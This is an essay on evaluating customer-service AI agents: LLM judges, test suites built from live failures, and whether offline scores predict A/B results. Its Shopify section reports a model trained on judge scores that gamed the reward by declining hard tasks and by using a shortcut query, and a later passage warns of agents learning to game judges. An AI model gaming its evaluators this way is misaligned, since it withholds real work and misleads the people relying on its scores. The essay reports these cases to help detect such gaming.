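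Some of the disagreement between judges and users came from the judges' instructions, which told them to reward the assistant for declining requests it had no power to fulfil, such as "send the red one". Claude and Gemini approved about 88% of the answers to such commands, but only 74% of the users were satisfied.

Türkmen and Keleş recommend combining several judges with direct user feedback. For the shop, reporting the two separately makes more sense. If the agent wrongly tells a customer that the refund window is 60 days, the customer will be pleased, and averaging their feedback with the judge's verdict would hide the error. The judges in their study are also at least a generation old, and the assistant answers single questions, so the exact figures may not apply to a current judge reading a full refund conversation.

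### Shopify's Sidekick

Shopify built a complete process of this kind for Sidekick, an assistant that helps merchants run their online shops, and described the process at a machine-learning conference in 2025. If a merchant asks which customers are from Toronto, Sidekick queries the customer data, filters it and shows the result.

The team started with carefully written test cases but replaced them with samples of real merchant conversations. These samples include requests that test writers might not expect, and each kind of request appears about as often as it does in practice. At least three product experts grade each conversation on several criteria, and the team measures how well the experts agree before using their grades.

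Shopify then built separate judges for different aspects of Sidekick's work. At first the judges agreed with the experts barely more often than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.02. Shopify raised this to 0.61 by repeatedly revising the judges' instructions. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.69, which Shopify treats as the most a judge can achieve. The company doesn't say whether it measured the 0.61 on conversations that it hadn't used to revise the instructions.

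As a further test, Shopify randomly decides for each conversation whether to keep the judge in the group of graders or replace it with another person. The team trusts the judge if it is hard to tell which groups contain it. This test can reveal a bias that an overall kappa hides, such as always grading one kind of request more harshly than people do.

The team tests many candidate versions of Sidekick by having a language model play the merchant. The model takes the goal from a real conversation and pursues it with each candidate. The team then picks the best candidate before any merchant sees it.

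Shopify also used the judges' scores as the reward for training a model, which exposed the judges' weaknesses. The model learned to score well without doing the work. Instead of attempting hard tasks, it explained why it couldn't help. When asked to find customers whose accounts were enabled, it searched for a customer tag containing "enabled" instead of using the account status field. Shopify had to update both the judges and the code checks to detect these tricks. Afterwards, the judges' average correlation with human judgments rose from 0.66 to 0.75.

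A team that revises prompts by hand can drift the same way, though more slowly, if it keeps whichever changes the judge scores highly. Shopify reports that the process catches regressions before release, but gives no figures on whether the gains it measured with simulated merchants also appeared with real ones.

### Turning a live failure into a task

Suppose a real customer returned one of two identical lamps, and the agent refunded both. The judge flags the conversation, and a person confirms the error. To turn the conversation into a test, the tester replaces the customer's personal details, restores the order to its state before the conversation, and records or simulates the tool responses. The tester also rewrites the customer's messages as private instructions telling the simulated user that one lamp is broken and the other is fine. The live conversation had no answer key, so the tester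 writes one, then checks that the old version of the agent fails the task and a reference solution passes it.

Herrera and colleagues' program replays the customer's actual reply as long as the new version's action means the same as the one in the log. Once the meanings differ, a simulated customer with the same goal takes over. This avoids the mismatched replies that come from using only recorded ones.

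The GitHub Copilot team at Microsoft also built tests from live failures. According to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), some early versions of the team's code suggestions inserted text in the wrong place, a fault that overall A/B results might not reveal. The team wrote 19 test cases, few enough to run on successive checkpoints during training.

Testers should keep old tasks in the suite when they add new ones, because a fix for one failure can cause another. When Commey added generic rules to the prompt of a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, the number of document-based questions it handled correctly fell from 26 out of 30 to 9. Testers should also score tasks made from past failures separately from a random sample of conversations, because the failure tasks show whether old failures have returned but can't be used to estimate how often the agent succeeds.

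### Why an offline gain may not appear online

Even if the criteria are the same and the judge makes no mistakes, an agent that passes more prepared tasks may not serve customers better. The new version might fix a problem that real customers rarely have. It might also follow the policy perfectly but ask for confirmation so often that customers give up.

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, a paper from Spotify, distinguishes four things a team might show about an offline test:

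1. The judge's verdicts match people's.
2. The test ranks different models as people would.
3. Within a single experiment, the change affects the outcome only through the test score.
4. Across many past changes, the effect on the score predicts the effect on the online outcome.

Most validation work shows the first or second, but deciding to release without an A/B test requires the fourth. Medical researchers learned this from drug trials, where a blood marker can correlate with longer survival among patients even though drugs that improve the marker don't prolong life.

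Schultzberg proves that the third and fourth are independent. Suppose the shop makes two changes, and each raises the policy score by 2 points. One makes the agent read orders more carefully, which resolves more requests, while the other makes it ask more questions, which drives customers away. The score could account for the entire effect on customers within each experiment, yet a 2-point gain doesn't predict whether the next change will help.

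The shop therefore needs a record of how each past change affected the offline score and the outcome measured in an A/B test. Both measurements are noisy, which makes the relationship between them look weaker than it is.

Schultzberg's example is a support agent with 200 past changes. The offline score is the share of sampled replies that resolve the request correctly under the policy. The online outcome is the share of requests resolved with no transfer to a person and no further contact within seven days.

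| | Offline score | Online outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of a change | +0.5 points | +0.05 points |
| Variance of the true effects | 4 | 0.09 |
| Variance added by measurement noise | 1 | 0.09 |
| Share of the observed variance that is real | 4/5 = 0.8 | 0.09/0.18 = 0.5 |

The true squared correlation between the two effects is 0.6, so the offline effect explains 60% of the variation in the online effect. The shop would observe only 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24 and might wrongly conclude that its test is nearly useless. Because it knows the standard error of each measurement, it can subtract the noise variance from each observed variance (5 − 1 = 4 and 0.18 − 0.09 = 0.09) and recover the 0.6.

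### When to ship, test or stop

With the corrected figures, the shop can calculate how likely a new change is to help. It needs the covariance of the two true effects, which is √(0.6 × 4 × 0.09) = 0.465. Dividing this by 5, the variance of the observed offline effects, gives 0.093, the expected online gain for each point gained offline:

expected online effect = 0.05 + 0.093 × (observed offline gain − 0.5)

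The actual effect varies around this prediction with a standard deviation of √(0.09 − 0.465²/5) = 0.216. If these effects follow a normal distribution, the chance that a change fails to help is at most 5% when its expected effect is at least 1.645 × 0.216 = 0.356 points. Solving for the offline gain gives the two limits:

- ship without an A/B test at 0.5 + (0.356 − 0.05) / 0.093 = +3.8 points or more
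- stop at 0.5 + (−0.356 − 0.05) / 0.093 = −3.9 points or less

Everything in between goes to an A/B test. A gain of 2 points still leaves a 19% chance that the change does nothing or makes things worse.

At these limits, the shop would ship 7.1% of its changes and stop 2.5%, so even with a good offline test, nine out of ten would still need an A/B test. If it accepted a 10% risk, the limits would be +2.9 and −3.0, and eight out of ten changes would still need one.

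The limit for shipping depends heavily on the noise in the new measurement. The example assumes a standard error of 1 point, but the shop's earlier comparison of versions A and B found a gain of 9.2 points with an interval of ±6.7, which implies a standard error of 3.4. If the shop's changes were otherwise like those in the example, the limit would rise to about 14 points. The gain of 9.2 would leave a 13% chance of no benefit, because a change that large is so rare that luck probably explains much of it.

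### What can make the limits wrong

The calculation relies on the next change being similar to past ones. In one of Schultzberg's simulations, the offline effect explained 72% of the online variation for one type of change, such as prompt edits, and 2% for another, such as new models. Pooling them gave 27%, which described neither type. When the simulation applied limits from the pooled data to the second type, 10.6% of the changes it shipped were harmful or useless, more than twice the 5% the limits were supposed to allow. The shop should therefore define its types of change in advance and calculate separate limits for each.

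That requires a lot of data. With 100 past changes, a fifth of the simulated records produced limits that violated the 5% guarantee, and with 400, the share was still 6%. The record may also be incomplete if the shop ran A/B tests only on versions that had done well offline. The correction can then subtract more noise than the remaining data contain and make the relationship look perfect.

Using the same judge before and after release can also make its grades seem to predict outcomes better than they do. Suppose the shop grades the live conversations in an A/B test and compares the grades with the outcomes of the same conversations. If that week's customers happen to be easy, both the grades and the outcomes rise, so their errors are correlated. When that correlation was 0.5, the estimated share of explained variation was 98%, although the true share was 60%. The offline score should come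 from separate conversations. The limits are also wrong if the judge's error rates differ between the two versions, as they might for the shop's version B.

Schultzberg applied the method to real data from Upworthy, a media site that tested different headlines for the same article. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the online outcome was the share of people who clicked. Across 183 experiments, the effects on ratings and clicks were both measured fairly precisely, but the corrected squared correlation between them was only 0.023. Even at 10% risk, a headline needed a rating gain of 134 points to ship without an A/B test. The scale allows a gain of at most 100, so every headline needed a test.

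The result comes from headlines rather than agents, and the judge rated clarity, while readers may click on whatever makes them curious. It therefore provides little evidence about how well a good test of refunds would predict real refunds. It does show that a precise score can have almost no predictive value, and that nothing ships under the method when that happens.

### Where offline gains did predict online ones

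Other companies report much closer relationships between offline and online results. In the production work at Nubank that Schultzberg cites, Gupta and colleagues compared an earlier baseline with ten versions of an agent that answers questions about card deliveries. Versions that failed fewer offline checks got better customer ratings and resolved more cases without a person. The best reduced the failure rate by 20–25 points, and the bank's satisfaction score rose by 37. One version that barely improved offline brought almost no gain online.

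Gupta and colleagues call the correlation strong but give no coefficient. The comparison also favours a strong correlation, because the baseline could only search help pages and transfer the customer, while later versions could track a card and send a new one. Any reasonable test would easily detect differences that large. The team also used the offline scores to exclude unpromising versions, which is the kind of selection Schultzberg warns about.

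Results from Nubank's other agents suggest that the relationship between offline failures and satisfaction differs between tasks. For debt management, offline failures fell by 3.5 points and satisfaction rose by 40. For credit limits, two kinds of failure fell by 15 and 11 points, and satisfaction rose by only 4.5. The offline checks also differed, but a limit on offline failures calculated from one agent would clearly be wrong for the other.

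The most careful positive evidence comes from Meta. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) studied 489 comparisons from 27 A/B experiments on a tool-using assistant. They trained a classifier to predict whether a user would return within six hours, and scored each version's answers to 4,832 fixed cases. They then used past experiments to convert score differences into expected changes in engagement. One input to this conversion was whether the new model was in a higher or lower capability tier than the old one.

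They froze the formula and applied it to the next eight experiments. Their F1 score combines the share of the formula's calls that were right with the share of real effects it found:

| Comparisons | Raw classifier: F1 / calls in the wrong direction | Frozen formula: F1 / calls in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|
| All 113 | 34.3% / 31 | 81.1% / 0 |
| Models from different tiers (35) | 3.0% / 31 | 97.1% / 0 |
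| Models from the same tier (78) | 63.0% / 0 | 66.7% / 0 |

When comparing versions from different tiers, the raw classifier nearly always picked the wrong one, and adding information about tiers corrected this. Within a tier, the formula was hardly better than the raw score, and only 25 of its 42 predictions matched a confirmed online effect. A shop that edits its prompts but keeps the same model is comparing versions within a tier. On a shared set of 157 comparisons, the calibrated classifier reached an F1 of 72.4%, while the best of five other offline evaluators in use at Meta, a mix of judges and rule-based checks, reached 46.7%.

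The choice of test cases also mattered. Li and colleagues had a judge look for the turns in real conversations where a good and a bad assistant would differ most. With 100 of these cases, the F1 was 66.3%, compared with 32.4% for 100 random ones, though the advantage disappeared as the sets grew to include all available cases. Letting a simulated user continue for three or four turns also seemed to help, but in a broader set of experiments the gain could have been due to chance.

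Meta measured engagement, but a user may come back within six hours because the first answer was wrong. For refunds, another contact is usually a bad sign. Li and colleagues recommend the formula only for choosing which versions to A/B test.

At the video platform Kuaishou, judges rated written proposals for changing how the platform ranks its recommendations. *A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation with the A/B test result of 0.67 for the overall rating and 0.74 for the correctness rating. These correlations are strong, but rating a proposal for a ranking formula is very different from rating a conversation with a customer.

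Copilot's final model completed code more accurately offline than its predecessor, but in an A/B test, users dismissed 12% more of its suggestions and kept 13% fewer characters after 30 seconds. The two comparisons are not exactly the same, because the online control also included a separate completion model. When the team kept the same model but changed how the editor displayed suggestions, dismissals fell to 10% below the control, although that difference was not significant after correction for the number of measures. Offline tests of the model alone could not have predicted this reversal. Across the team's many candidates, one association between an offline and an online measure changed sign from one phase of the project to the next.

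Most of the successes in predicting A/B results from offline scores involve large differences between versions, or a formula fitted to past experiments of the same kind. Until the shop has a record of such experiments, it can use offline scores to reject bad versions and choose which others to A/B test. For each test, it should save the offline and online effects and their standard errors.

### Auditing changes that skip the A/B test

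If the shop starts to ship some changes on offline evidence alone, it will no longer learn how those changes perform with real users. If prompt revisions gradually teach the agent to game the judge's scoring, as training did at Shopify, the largest offline gains would be the least trustworthy, but the shop would not run A/B tests to check them.

Schultzberg proposes testing a random sample of these changes anyway. The shop releases each sampled change to most customers and keeps a small random group on the old version, so the audit doesn't delay the release. If the audited changes help less than the formula predicted, the shop goes back to testing every change.

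In a simulation with limits set for 10% risk, offline gains above 2 points stopped leading to better outcomes partway through. Without audits, 31% of the changes shipped after that point were harmful or useless. A monitor that used only the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in 1.7% of runs. With audits of 40% of shipped changes, it detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically after three or four rounds of 150 proposed changes each.

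Few shops work on that scale. At the 5% limit, a shop that makes 50 changes a year would ship three or four of them without a test, and auditing 40% of those would yield one or two results a year. It would take years to notice a problem, so such a shop should A/B test every change.
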